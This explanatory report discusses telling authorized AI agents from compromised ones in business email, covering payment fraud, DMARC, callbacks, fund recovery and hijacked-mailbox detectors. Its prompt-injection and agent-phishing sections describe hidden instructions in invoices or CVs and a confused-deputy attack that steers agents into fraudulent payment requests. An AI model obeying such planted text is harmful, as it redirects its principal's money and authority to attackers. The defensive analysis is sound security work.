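# Telling authorized AI agents apart from compromised ones in organizational communication

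## Genuine, impersonated and compromised agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or calling other software, for a person or organization, called its principal. Companies now connect agents to their inboxes to sort mail, look up internal data and write replies, so employees and suppliers receive requests that no person typed. Anyone who gets such a request has to work out whether the agent is the one it claims to be, whether its principal authorized the request, and whether the agent still serves that principal.

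There is no settled method for telling authorized agents from compromised ones. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its open questions include how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how it might convey the intent behind the action, and how to handle authority that someone else has delegated to it. The project's first stage is limited to agents inside an enterprise and excludes those from untrusted outside sources.

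### One message, five explanations

Suppose a company's purchasing manager has an agent that handles orders and supplier correspondence. The agent emails accounts payable to say that a supplier has changed banks, and asks the department to update the supplier's bank details before paying a $48,000 invoice. Criminals have long sent the same request in the name of human employees. Such requests are typical of business email compromise (BEC), a costly fraud in which criminals use a spoofed or taken-over business email account to redirect money or data.

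The request may be genuine. The supplier really has moved its account, the manager wants the records corrected, and the agent does what the manager asked. (The money can still go astray if a swindler has fooled the manager about the supplier, but then the fault does not lie with the agent.)

It may come from an impersonated agent, meaning an attacker's message or software that pretends to be the purchasing agent. The real agent has no part in the exchange. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe a similar case in health care, in which a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent process a patient's claim together and a malicious third agent poses as the hospital's to submit fraudulent claims.

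The attacker may instead have a stolen credential. A credential is whatever the agent presents to prove its identity or permissions, usually a cryptographic key or token. With a copy, the attacker can send mail from the agent's real address without tampering with the agent itself.

A hijacked agent is the genuine agent, running in its usual environment with its own valid credentials, but an attacker has manipulated it into serving the attacker's goals. For example, the agent might read an email that appears to come from a supplier and leads it to help commit fraud.

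In the remaining case, the principal is compromised. An attacker who controls the manager's account gives the agent an order, and the agent obeys it as it would obey the manager. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, built a test on this assumption at Okta, which sells identity-management software. In their scenario, an attacker had taken over the Telegram account that an owner used to direct an agent, and so controlled the agent and everything it could reach.

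"Compromised agent" is the general name for a stolen credential, a hijacked agent or a compromised principal.

| Explanation | Who sends the email | What accounts payable sees | Where signs of fraud might be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine request | The agent, for the manager | The usual address | Nowhere |
| Impersonated agent | The attacker's software | A forged or look-alike address | The message itself |
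| Stolen credential | The attacker's software, with the agent's key or token | The usual address | Sign-in records, which may show an unfamiliar machine or place |
| Hijacked agent | The agent, for the attacker | The usual address | The material the agent read before it wrote |
| Compromised principal | The agent, on an order from the manager's account | The usual address | The manager's account, which someone else has entered |

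A careful clerk with good mail filters has a chance of catching an impersonated agent, because the attacker has to fake something the clerk receives. In the other fraudulent cases, the email can be identical to a genuine one, and the evidence is in records that an accounts payable clerk does not normally see. *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), a report from the data-security company Varonis, notes that internal email from a trusted corporate account gets past both technical filters and readers' suspicion.

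### Whose mailbox the agent uses

The sender address on an agent's message depends on how the organization has set the agent up. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, documentation for a preview version of its agent-management tools, describes two arrangements. An agent can act on behalf of a user, with that user's permissions, and its actions then look like the user's own. It can also act under its own identity and write from its own mailbox.

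Microsoft (2025) announced "agentic users", accounts that give AI agents their own mailbox, an entry in the company directory and a place in the organization chart. These accounts have no passwords, and the agent obtains tokens to act through its account. Because the directory marks the account as an agent's, a colleague in accounts payable who received an email from it could at least look up whether the sender was an agent.

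When an agent writes from the manager's mailbox, the recipient has less evidence of who sent the message. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber worked through a scenario in which an agent used an employee's mailbox to send an email titled "Here is your invoice" to a chief financial officer at another company. The sending company's audit log, from May 2026, contains an identifier for the agent as well as the employee's address. Graeber had to match entries across three logs to reconstruct what happened, and he inferred from the values of two fields that the agent was acting for a person, since Microsoft doesn't label this explicitly. The audit log also records a setting not to save the message to the Sent Items folder, where the employee might have noticed it. The recipient sees only an email from the employee's address and has none of these records.

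### What each check establishes

The technical defenses against these threats depend on a few terms, and much of the confusion about agents comes from using one of them to mean another.

A digital signature is a string of bits that a sender computes from a message with a private key. Anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a valid signature is evidence that nobody has altered the message and that the holder of the private key signed it. It cannot show that the holder is the rightful one, so NIST says the system's security depends on keeping the private key secret. A thief who has the purchasing agent's key can produce valid signatures, and so can the purchasing agent itself after an attacker hijacks it.

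Authentication confirms who or what is making a request, for instance by checking a signature. Authorization determines what an authenticated party may do. After the company's mail server authenticates the purchasing agent, it must still check whether that agent may send mail to accounts payable.

A token is a piece of data, usually signed and short-lived, that a server accepts as proof of authorization. Tokens are central to OAuth, the standard that people use to let one application use their accounts in another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defined the "bearer token", which works for any party that possesses it. A stolen token is as useful to a thief as to the agent because the holder does not also have to prove possession of a key.

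A token's scope is the set of permissions attached to it. Jones and Hardt defined separate error codes for two kinds of refusal. A server returns "invalid_token" when the token is expired, revoked or malformed, and "insufficient_scope" when the token is valid but the request needs more permissions than it grants. The second code exists because a valid token was not meant to authorize every request.

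Scopes are also coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary scope such as "email.send" does not specify the task, the recipient or the limits on the email's content. The purchasing agent needs permission to send email for many harmless tasks, and the same permission covers the request to change the supplier's bank details.

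The example involves two authorization decisions. The mail server determines whether the agent may send an email, and accounts payable decides whether a request from this agent is enough to change where $48,000 goes. Even if the mail server correctly allows the email, that doesn't authorize the change to the bank details, but the clerk can easily mistake the email's arrival for that authorization.

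Delegation means giving an agent limited authority while keeping agent and principal distinguishable. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, contrasts it with impersonation, in which the agent receives some of the principal's rights and becomes indistinguishable from the principal wherever those rights apply. (Impersonation here is something a company permits, not an attacker faking an agent.) With delegation, a token can name both parties, so the server can identify the agent as acting for the manager. The email in Graeber's scenario falls between the two, because the sender's logs distinguish the agent from the employee, as delegation requires, but the recipient cannot.

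South and colleagues want third parties to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for its actions. This would be a large improvement on a sender line alone and would defeat most impersonated agents. However, a hijacked purchasing agent would still pass, because it is an AI agent, acts for the manager, and has permission to write to accounts payable. Verifying these three facts doesn't reveal what prompted the agent to send a particular email.

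### Prompt injection and agent phishing

Attackers hijack agents mainly through prompt injection, which means placing text in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In the purchasing example, an attacker might hide a line in a PDF invoice telling the agent to request new bank details for the supplier. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores job applications and approves a candidate because of an order hidden in the CV. David C traces the weakness to how large language models work. A database can keep commands strictly separate from stored data, but a language model receives its developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between them.

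Agent phishing is a plausible request sent to an agent by someone who has no right to make it, and it needs no hidden text. For example, a stranger posing as a supplier's bookkeeper might email an agent to say that the supplier has a new bank and ask it to let accounts payable know. According to Varonis, the attack succeeds when the agent acts before verifying who asked. Varonis concedes that some cases fall between phishing and attacks that use hidden commands, since any request carries an implicit instruction. The distinction is still useful because the defenses differ. A filter for hidden commands would find little in such an email, but checking the sender's identity would help.

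### The confused deputy

Computer security named this kind of failure decades before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a system directory. The staff let the compiler write to files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records.

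Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It should have used the user's authority for the debugging output and its own only for the statistics, but it had no way to mark which one a given request relied on. No one had stolen a password or tampered with the compiler, and the operating system applied its rules correctly. A confused deputy, then, is a program with legitimate authority that someone leads to use that authority for a party who lacks it.

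A hijacked purchasing agent fits the description closely. The attacker cannot send accounts payable a credible request from inside the company, but the agent can. The attacker supplies the account number, much as Tymshare's user supplied the file name, and the agent submits it with the manager's authority. Like the operating system, accounts payable then sees a request from a party entitled to make it. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar attack. A user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, one of the messages contains text asking for a payment, and the agent hands the job to a second agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays.

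An attacker with a stolen credential acts directly, so there is no deputy to confuse. When a principal is compromised, the order arrives through the channel the agent is supposed to obey, so even an agent that kept the manager's instructions perfectly separate from everyone else's would carry it out.

Hardy proposed that the user hand the compiler a "capability" instead of a bare file name. A capability both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and the compiler could not apply its own permission by accident. This works because a compiler handles its inputs in fixed ways. But David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" and that developers can reduce the risk but not remove it, so they should limit what a confused model can do.

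He cites a simple rule for this from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Once the purchasing agent had read an email from the supplier, it could ask accounts payable for no more than the supplier could. The bank-details request would then count as an unverified letter from outside, which is how accounts payable ought to treat it. But a purchasing agent spends much of its time reading suppliers' mail, so under a strict version of the rule it would seldom have the manager's authority when it needed it.

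## Business email compromise and what email authentication proves

Accounts payable departments had reason to distrust emailed changes of bank details long before AI agents could send them. In 2025, victims of business email compromise (BEC) filed 24,768 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) and reported losses of $3.046 billion, up from 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. Part of that increase is a recovery from a dip, since reported losses were $2.95 billion in 2023. An FBI leaflet ranks BEC second among types of online crime by money lost, behind investment fraud. The totals leave out an unknown number of victims who never file a report, as CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes.

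Wire transfers and ACH, the US network for transfers between bank accounts, almost certainly account for 86% of the BEC losses in the FBI's report. CyberScoop says that wire transfers made up the bulk of the losses. Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, a law firm's summary, draws on the same chart but attributes the 86% to cryptocurrency. That can't be right, because the FBI's own tables show only 1,526 BEC complaints with any connection to cryptocurrency, and these accounted for $83.8 million, less than 3% of the losses. The payment method matters for recovery because a bank can sometimes recall a wire.

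In 2025, only 135 BEC complaints mentioned AI, with losses of about $30 million, or 1% of the total. The FBI's examples include AI-generated emails that mimic company officials and cloned voices used to request wire transfers. The true share may well be higher, because victims often can't tell whether AI wrote an email.

### From sending server to inbox

For most of email's history, anyone could write any address in a message's From line. Three standards now make this harder: Sender Policy Framework (SPF), DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), and Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC). *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current version of DMARC, which builds on the other two. All three deal with the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign.

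Suppose the supplier in the purchasing example has its own agent, which emails an invoice from billing@supplier.example. When the supplier's mail server connects to the company's, it first gives a return address for notices of failed delivery. The clerk in accounts payable doesn't normally see this address. The message has a separate From line, and the basic mail protocol does not require the address there to match the return address.

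SPF checks the return address. The supplier uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names, to publish a list of the machines that may send its mail. The company's server looks up the list for the domain in the return address and checks whether the connecting machine is on it.

With DKIM, the supplier's server digitally signs the invoice with a private key before sending it and adds a header that names the signing domain. The company's server fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS records and verifies the signature. A pass shows that the domain took some responsibility for the message and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way.

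A criminal can pass both SPF and DKIM and still forge the From line. The owner of crook.example can publish an SPF list for that domain, sign mail with its key, and put billing@supplier.example in the From line the clerk sees. Both checks pass because they verify crook.example rather than the domain in the From line.

DMARC closes this gap by comparing domains, a step called alignment. The company's server takes the domain from the From line and looks for a policy record, in this case at _dmarc.supplier.example. The message passes if either the domain that passed SPF or the one that passed DKIM matches the domain in the From line. Under "relaxed" alignment, the default, the two domains only have to belong to the same organization, so mail.supplier.example matches supplier.example. "Strict" alignment requires them to be identical. The supplier's invoice passes, while the forgery fails because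 crook.example does not match supplier.example.

In the policy record, the domain's owner also states how it would like receiving servers to handle messages that fail DMARC. "None" means the owner has no preference, "quarantine" means it wants the message treated as suspicious, and "reject" means it considers the use of the domain invalid. If the supplier has published no record, DMARC doesn't apply to its mail.

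Domain owners have good reasons not to start with "reject", because legitimate mail can fail authentication too. When a university forwards a graduate's mail to a personal mailbox, SPF usually fails because the university's server is not on the original sender's SPF list. The DKIM signature generally survives forwarding, but a mailing list that adds a footer can break it. Large organizations also tend to have forgotten servers and outside services that send mail in their name. Herr and Levine advise owners to begin with "none" and study the reports that receiving servers send back, which may take many months. They recommend against "reject" for domains whose users might post to mailing lists.

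The receiving server decides whether to deliver a message. Herr and Levine tell receivers not to refuse a message solely because the domain's policy is "reject", and to treat it as suspicious if they have no other evidence. They concede that few receivers follow this advice, and that servers often reject legitimate mailing-list messages as a result. A company can therefore run all three checks and still deliver some forgeries or lose some genuine mail.

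### What a pass proves

A DMARC pass shows that the owner of the domain in the From line authorized its use for the message, either by listing the machine that delivered the message or by signing it. DMARC does not validate the part of the address before the @ sign. The sending company's mail server may restrict which addresses each employee or agent can send from, but the recipient cannot check those restrictions from the DMARC result.

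An SPF record can also authorize more senders than the domain owner intended. According to Herr and Levine, many organizations have published SPF records that cover very large ranges of network addresses. Any machine in those ranges can pass SPF for the organization's domain, so Herr and Levine urge owners to review their records.

A DMARC pass does not show that a message's content is trustworthy or that the domain's owner is honest. If the purchasing agent emails the supplier from the company's domain and asks it to ship an order to a different warehouse, the supplier's server records the same pass whether the request is genuine or the result of a stolen credential, a hijacked agent or a compromised principal. The pass also does not show who wrote the message or why, or whether the writer was a person or an agent. The DMARC standard explicitly excludes authenticating anything other than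 domains.

Email authentication therefore helps against impersonation of an agent, but it cannot show the recipient whether the agent has been compromised. It also covers only some of the impersonation methods that criminals use.

### Spoofed addresses, lookalike domains and taken-over mailboxes

| Form of BEC | What the recipient sees | Result of the three checks |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed address | The supplier's exact domain | DMARC fails, if the supplier has published a record |
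| Lookalike domain | A domain that resembles the supplier's | All three can pass, for the criminal's domain |
| Taken-over mailbox | The supplier's real address | All three normally pass |

In the first form, the criminal writes the supplier's real domain in the From line without access to the supplier's systems. DMARC was built for this case and works well when the supplier asks for quarantine or rejection and the recipient's server complies.

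A criminal who uses a lookalike domain does not need to forge anything. He registers a name such as supp1ier.example, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and as its rightful owner can publish an SPF list, a signing key and a DMARC record. His message correctly passes the checks, because supp1ier.example did authorize it, but the clerk thinks it came from the real supplier. A cruder trick is to send from an unrelated account with the supplier's name as the display name, which many mail programs show in place of the address. Herr and Levine state that DMARC does not address either trick.

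In the third form, the criminal has signed in to the supplier's mailbox, perhaps with a stolen password. His messages leave through the supplier's server, which signs them as usual. He can also read old correspondence, copy the layout of genuine invoices and wait until a payment is due. Defenders then have to look for signs in the content of the mail or the behavior of the mailbox, as behavioral detectors do.

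The FBI's totals do not separate the three forms, so we cannot use them to calculate how much universal use of DMARC would have reduced the $3.046 billion in losses.

### Three payments that went astray

On March 13, 2026, the town of Surfside Beach, South Carolina, sent $545,598.30 to criminals. The town meant it as the fourth payment to Wildcat Contractors, which was burying power and fiber-optic lines along a main road. According to Paubox's *Town lost $545,000 after verifying payment change by email*, the criminals had registered a domain that imitated the town's four days earlier, and they also had one that imitated the contractor's. With both domains, they could insert themselves into an existing conversation and control what each party saw.

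The criminals used two imitation domains, one with an extra "s" and the other with a capital "I" in place of a lowercase "l", according to *The Industrialized Fraud Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) by Kroll, a firm that investigates such frauds. They asked the town to pay by ACH instead of by check. *What a $545,000 email scam in a South Carolina beach town reveals* (Sellers, 2026) adds that they supplied an account in Utah and a forged signature. Neither side realized what had happened for 45 days.

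The town had tried to verify the change by email, but the criminals were in the middle of the conversation and could answer the question themselves.

How the criminals learned about the payment is in dispute. Investigators found no intrusion into the town's systems. WWAY's *Surfside Beach says investigators traced $545K payment scam to contractor’s side* reports that the mayor said the insurer's investigators had traced the breach to the contractor's side, while the contractor's president denied that anyone had compromised its email. Either way, DMARC would not have been a reliable defense, because the criminals owned the domains they wrote from. A filter that flags newly registered domains might have warned the contractor that someone was imitating the town's address. A phone call to the contractor, on a number the town already had, would very probably have stopped the payment.

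Cabarrus County, North Carolina, lost a larger sum in a similar way. On November 27, 2018, county staff received an email asking them to change the bank account for the general contractor on a new high school. They then received a signed electronic payment form and signed bank documents, which all looked legitimate, and made the change. On December 21 the county paid $2,504,601 into the new account. It later recovered about $770,000 with its bank's help, leaving a loss of $1.7 million, according to Trend Micro's *US$1.7 Million Stolen From North Carolina County*. The paperwork was no further evidence that the request was genuine, because it came from the same people as the email. Here too, a call to the contractor would have exposed the fraud, and the staff had more than three weeks to make one.

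In the third example, the criminals used a real mailbox. First Reliance Bancshares' *How to Avoid a Scam* (2024), a bank's advice to customers, describes criminals who broke into a supplier's email and sent invoices with altered bank details. The invoices were otherwise perfect copies, sent from the supplier's actual address with the earlier correspondence attached. The customer paid $190,000. Because the criminals also diverted mail sent to that address, the supplier would not have received an emailed question about the new account. The fraud was discovered when the supplier phoned about the missing payment. The bank does not name the companies, so the story is weaker evidence than the two public cases, but it shows why SPF, DKIM and DMARC don't help when a message really does come from the supplier's account. The customer would have prevented the fraud by phoning the supplier before paying.

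### Callbacks, second approvers and holds

The usual advice after such cases is to confirm new bank details by phone. Moneywise tells businesses to call the supplier on a number they already know, not one in the email. The number has to predate the request, because a criminal who sends false bank details can also send a false phone number. The employee also has to place the call, because an incoming call from a familiar voice is no longer good confirmation. Adams and Reese warn that cloned voices may weaken some voice-based checks. A criminal would need to control the supplier's phone line as well as the email conversation to defeat a call to a number on file.

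A callback is particularly useful when the request comes from an agent. With the $48,000 invoice, the clerk would gain nothing by asking a hijacked agent to confirm the new bank details, or by emailing a manager whose account an attacker controls. The supplier knows whether it has changed banks, and the clerk can ask it without first working out what, if anything, is wrong with the agent. This only works when an outside party can confirm the request. If the agent asked a colleague for a confidential customer list, no supplier could do so, and the colleague would have to reach the manager through a channel the attacker did not control.

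Under two-person approval, one employee enters the new details or the payment and a second must release it. This protects against a dishonest employee and against a criminal who has taken over a single account. It does much less when both employees rely on the same forged email. The same problem would arise if a company used two agents to approve a payment and both read the same doctored invoice. The second approver adds more protection if the job includes checking that somebody made the call, whom the caller reached, and where the caller found the number.

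A hold delays payments to an account whose details have recently changed. During the delay, the company can write to the supplier at the contact details it had before the change, giving the real supplier a chance to object. This notice matters more than the delay itself, since Cabarrus County had 24 days between the first email and the payment, but the time did not help because the county did not learn from the contractor that the request was false. At Surfside Beach, a hold without notice would have had to last longer than six weeks to work.

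The evidence for these procedures is mostly indirect. Kroll says a single call could have prevented the loss at Surfside Beach. Kroll made this judgment in hindsight and sells help with such incidents, though the mechanism of the fraud supports its claim. Case reports cannot show how often callbacks succeed, because a fraud that a clerk stops with a phone call seldom becomes a case report. To measure the effect, researchers would need to count attempted frauds at companies with and without the procedure.

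National statistics are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In the UK, losses to invoice and mandate scams, in which criminals redirect a legitimate payment, fell by 4% in 2025 to £41.3 million. Losses from business and other non-personal accounts fell by 13% to £28 million. Salvador (2026), in *Why invoice fraud remains a business risk as payments go digital*, takes these figures from the trade body UK Finance. Better checks by companies may have contributed, but losses could equally have fallen because there were fewer attempts or because banks improved their controls.

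### Recalling the money

If a payment has gone out, the victim's best chance of recovering it is to have a bank freeze the money before the criminals move it. The FBI tells victims to contact their bank immediately, request a recall, and file a complaint with the transaction details. IC3's Recovery Asset Team has worked with banks to freeze stolen funds since 2018. If the team learns the money has moved to a second account, it can ask for a freeze there too. For transfers abroad, it works through the US Treasury's financial-crimes network and the FBI's overseas offices.

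In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents in which criminals had tried to steal a total of $1.164 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, which the FBI reports as a 58% success rate. This rate measures the share of money frozen, not the share of victims who got their money back, and frozen money has not yet been returned. The rate also covers several kinds of fraud. BEC used to make up most of the incidents, but cases of fake technical support and bank account takeovers increased in 2025. The rate includes only incidents the team took up, while victims reported $17.7 billion in losses to all online fraud that year, so a typical victim should not expect a 58% chance of recovery.

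Two linked cases from the same report show how much recovering money depends on speed and luck. In March 2025, an elderly home buyer in Missouri followed emailed instructions that appeared to come from a title company and sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The team had the account frozen. In April, a city government in Oregon fell for a separate BEC fraud and wired more than $6 million to the same account. The earlier freeze had made the receiving bank suspicious, so it asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the wire. Nothing in the FBI's description suggests that the receiving bank would have asked if the criminals had used a new account.

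The Oregon case is also the best evidence here that confirmation works. The receiving bank asked the other bank whether the instructions were valid, through a channel the criminals did not control. It did not need to know how the criminals had deceived the city or whose mailbox they had used.

Official help can succeed when private efforts fail. In August 2025, home buyers wired over $449,000 after someone impersonated their attorneys by email. They reported the fraud to their bank, and their real attorneys tried to reach the receiving bank but couldn't. After the buyers filed a complaint, the Recovery Asset Team requested a freeze, and the full amount was still in the account. Cabarrus County got back roughly 31% of its payment after weeks. Surfside Beach didn't discover its loss for 45 days, and by then, according to Kroll, the money was long gone.

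## Detecting hijacked mailboxes by their behavior

Mail from a hijacked mailbox (one that an attacker has signed in to) passes domain checks, so researchers turned to behavior: how the owner writes, to whom, at what hours and with which links, and where the owner signs in from.

Mail from a hijacked mailbox often isn't filtered while it stays inside a company. Dube (2025) explains in *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* that many organizations don't scan messages between employees. Scanning costs money, some companies see little benefit in it, and some email systems have no place to insert a filter.

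### Learning an owner's habits

*That Ain't You* (Stringhini and Thonnard, 2014) describes IdentityMailer, a system that checks each email against a profile of the mailbox's owner before it leaves the sender's organization. If the email doesn't match the profile, the owner has to confirm it, for instance by entering a code sent to a phone. An attacker who has only the mailbox cannot do this, so the system discards the email.

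The profile covers three kinds of habit. Writing habits include the frequency of letters and punctuation marks, the use of several hundred function words such as "although", and the way the owner formats dates and lists. Composition habits include signatures, attachments, the sites the owner links to, and the hour and weekday of sending. Interaction habits are the addresses and domains the owner writes to. For each owner, Stringhini and Thonnard trained a classifier on the owner's emails and an equal number by other people, because a habit the whole office shares is not evidence of who wrote a message.

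Stringhini and Thonnard used 126,075 emails from 148 users at Enron, the energy company whose mail became public during legal investigations. To simulate attacks, they put Enron users' addresses in the From lines of real malicious emails, including 546 spearphishing messages (phishing aimed at a particular person or organization) that had slipped past existing defenses. For owners with at least 1,000 sent emails, the detector caught about 90% of the attacks but also challenged 1 in 12 genuine emails. For owners with 8,000 sent emails, the rate of needless challenges fell to 1 in 58. An employee who sends 33 emails a day, the average they cite, would face nearly three needless challenges a day at 1 in 12 and about one every two days at 1 in 58.

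The 90% figure is probably too optimistic, because the people who wrote those attacks had never seen the Enron mailboxes and could not imitate their owners. The researchers then simulated imitation by adjusting the attacks' measured features to match the owner's busiest hour, most frequent contact and 20 most common words. This let a further 8.4% of the emails through on average, but it made the attacks easier to detect for 65 of the 148 users. An attacker with access to one mailbox can see which habits are common in it, but not which of them distinguish the owner from colleagues. The test only adjusted measurements, however, and a criminal who reads a year of correspondence before writing a new message might do better.

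### A thousand false alarms a day

One needless challenge in 58 is too many when attacks are rare. Suppose a company handles a million messages a day, of which ten are malicious, and its detector catches nine. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the genuine messages, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, so under 1% of its alerts are real. If it wrongly flags only one genuine message in a million, it raises about one false alarm, and nine out of ten alerts are real.

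In general, let *b* be the base rate (the share of messages that are malicious), *d* the share of malicious messages that the detector catches, and *f* the share of genuine messages that it wrongly flags. Bayes' theorem then gives:

share of alerts that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In the example, *b* is 0.00001, so *f* has to be about that small before most alerts are real. Catching more attacks barely helps. With *f* at 0.1%, catching all ten malicious messages instead of nine would raise the share of real alerts from 0.89% to 0.99%.

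The argument goes back to *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000). The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare intrusions are. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms would be correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be. He expected the person on duty to learn to ignore such a system. Drawing on studies of power stations and paper mills, he suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

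At its better rate of 1 in 58, IdentityMailer would raise about 17,000 false alarms per million messages. Each alarm goes to the sender, who can clear it in seconds, so no analyst has to investigate. But the sender's organization has to run the system, so a clerk who receives an email from a supplier's hijacked mailbox gets no protection unless the supplier has installed it.

### Links and logins

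Later researchers cut the false alarms by looking for a narrower kind of attack. In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) looked only for emails that lead an employee to a fake login page. They had records of 372 million emails sent and received over nearly four years at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and logs of web visits and logins, but not the text of the messages.

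Their detector scored an email only when someone clicked a link in it. Two features described the link: how often employees had visited that site before, and how long ago the first visit was. Two more described the sender. To check for a hijacked mailbox, the detector looked at whether the email was sent during a login from a network address that was new for the sender. If so, it looked up the address's city and counted how many employees had ever logged in from there and how often this sender had.

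The detector then ranked each click by how many other clicks it was at least as suspicious as on every feature. A link to an unknown site, sent from a city where nobody at the laboratory had ever logged in, would score high. A remote worker's login from a small town would not, because that worker had logged in from there many times. Standard anomaly detectors tend to flag anything odd on a single feature, and when limited to ten alerts a day, they found three or four of the 19 known attacks. The new method found 17, with a false positive rate of 0.004%.

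Only two of the 19 attacks came from hijacked mailboxes. The detector caught both, but two cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate. It missed two of the other 17 attacks, one of which did not obtain a password. The other stole an employee's password through a page hosted on Dropbox, a site with a good reputation. The laboratory chose not to decrypt HTTPS traffic, so its web monitor could not inspect that page or any other linked page on an encrypted site.

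Roughly one alert in 500 was real, so few that Axelsson would expect an operator to stop reading them. The laboratory's analysts kept up because they typically got only seven alerts a day and could dismiss over 98% by glancing at the subject, sender and link. One analyst could get through a month's alerts in less than 15 minutes. So whether analysts can keep up depends on the number of alerts and the time each one takes, as well as the share that is real.

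Two years later, a second team studied hijacked mailboxes directly and on a much larger scale. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) used 113 million emails that employees of 92 organizations had sent in 2018. All 92 were customers of Barracuda Networks, a security company that employed several of the researchers. "Lateral phishing" is phishing from a hijacked work account to new victims, often the owner's colleagues.

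This detector needed only email data. Its features were the number of recipients, the similarity of the recipient list to lists from the previous month, the presence of any of about 150 phrases common in phishing, and the rarity of the linked sites. It combined these features with a random forest, a classifier that takes the votes of many decision trees. The worldwide popularity of the linked site and the number of recipients accounted for about three quarters of the total feature weight.

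In the test period, the detector found 96 of the 110 known incidents (87.3%), including 49 that nobody had reported. It raised 316 false alarms on 87 million emails, a rate of 0.00036%. But only 23.3% of its alerts were real incidents, because the data held little more than one known incident per million emails, well below the ten per million assumed in the example above.

The detector missed 22 incidents across the training and test periods, 12 of which used malicious attachments, which it was not built to find. The true number of misses is unknown because Ho and colleagues could count only attacks that a user had reported or one of their own methods had found. A message that fooled its only reader would be in neither group.

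Their description of the attackers probably still applies better than the detection rate does. Of the 180 incidents, 147 fell within the owner's normal sending hours, although earlier researchers had hoped to catch intruders by their unusual hours. Only 7% of the incidents had content specific to the victim or the organization. Of the 107 attackers who received a reply to their phishing, 27 wrote back to reassure the recipient, for instance with "Yes I sent it to you". Thirty attackers quickly deleted the phishing emails or the replies so the owner would not see them.

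### Fraud without a link

The detectors from 2017 and 2019 need a link, so they cannot score most payment fraud, such as an email that only asks to change a supplier's bank details. Cidon, Gavish and colleagues (2019), in *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise*, examined 3,000 randomly chosen BEC attacks and found that about 60% were plain text. Nearly half of all the attacks asked for a wire transfer.

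Cidon and colleagues built BEC-Guard, a Barracuda product that works in two stages. The first stage examines only the header, checking whether an employee's name appears with an address the employee doesn't normally use, or whether replies would go to an address other than the sender's. If the header looks like an impersonation, the second stage examines the body. One classifier compares the wording with known fraud, in which phrases such as "urgent response" are common, and another checks whether any link leads to an obscure or newly registered site.

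The researchers tested BEC-Guard on 200 million emails from several hundred organizations, including 4,221 labeled attacks, half of which they used for training. The header check alone caught every labeled attack but flagged 1 in 6,300 genuine emails. With the second stage added, the system caught 96.9% of the attacks and wrongly flagged one email in 5.3 million, and 98.2% of its alerts were correct.

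These are the best figures of the four studies, but they don't apply to hijacked mailboxes. BEC-Guard detects outsiders who pose as employees, and Cidon and colleagues state that account takeover is outside its scope. When an attacker writes from the manager's real mailbox, the name and address match as usual, so the first classifier doesn't flag the email and the second stage never runs. The researchers point to other signals for this case: unusual recipients, suspicious logins, and new inbox rules, such as one that deletes outgoing mail.

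BEC-Guard's misses matter for supplier fraud too. One missed email asked for gift card information, which earlier attacks had not requested. Across five customers that had reported misses, BEC-Guard caught 60 attacks and missed five in a month. In two of the missed attacks, the criminal impersonated somebody outside the company, so an email from a false supplier could be missed in the same way.

| Detector | Attacks it looks for | Share caught | False alarms per million messages |
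|---|---|---|---|
| IdentityMailer, Stringhini and Thonnard | Any email the owner did not write | About 90%, after 1,000 sent emails | About 83,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2017 | Clicked links to fake login pages | 17 of 19 | About 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2019 | Phishing links from hijacked mailboxes | 87.3% | About 4 |
| BEC-Guard, Cidon and colleagues | Outsiders posing as employees | 96.9% | About 0.2 |

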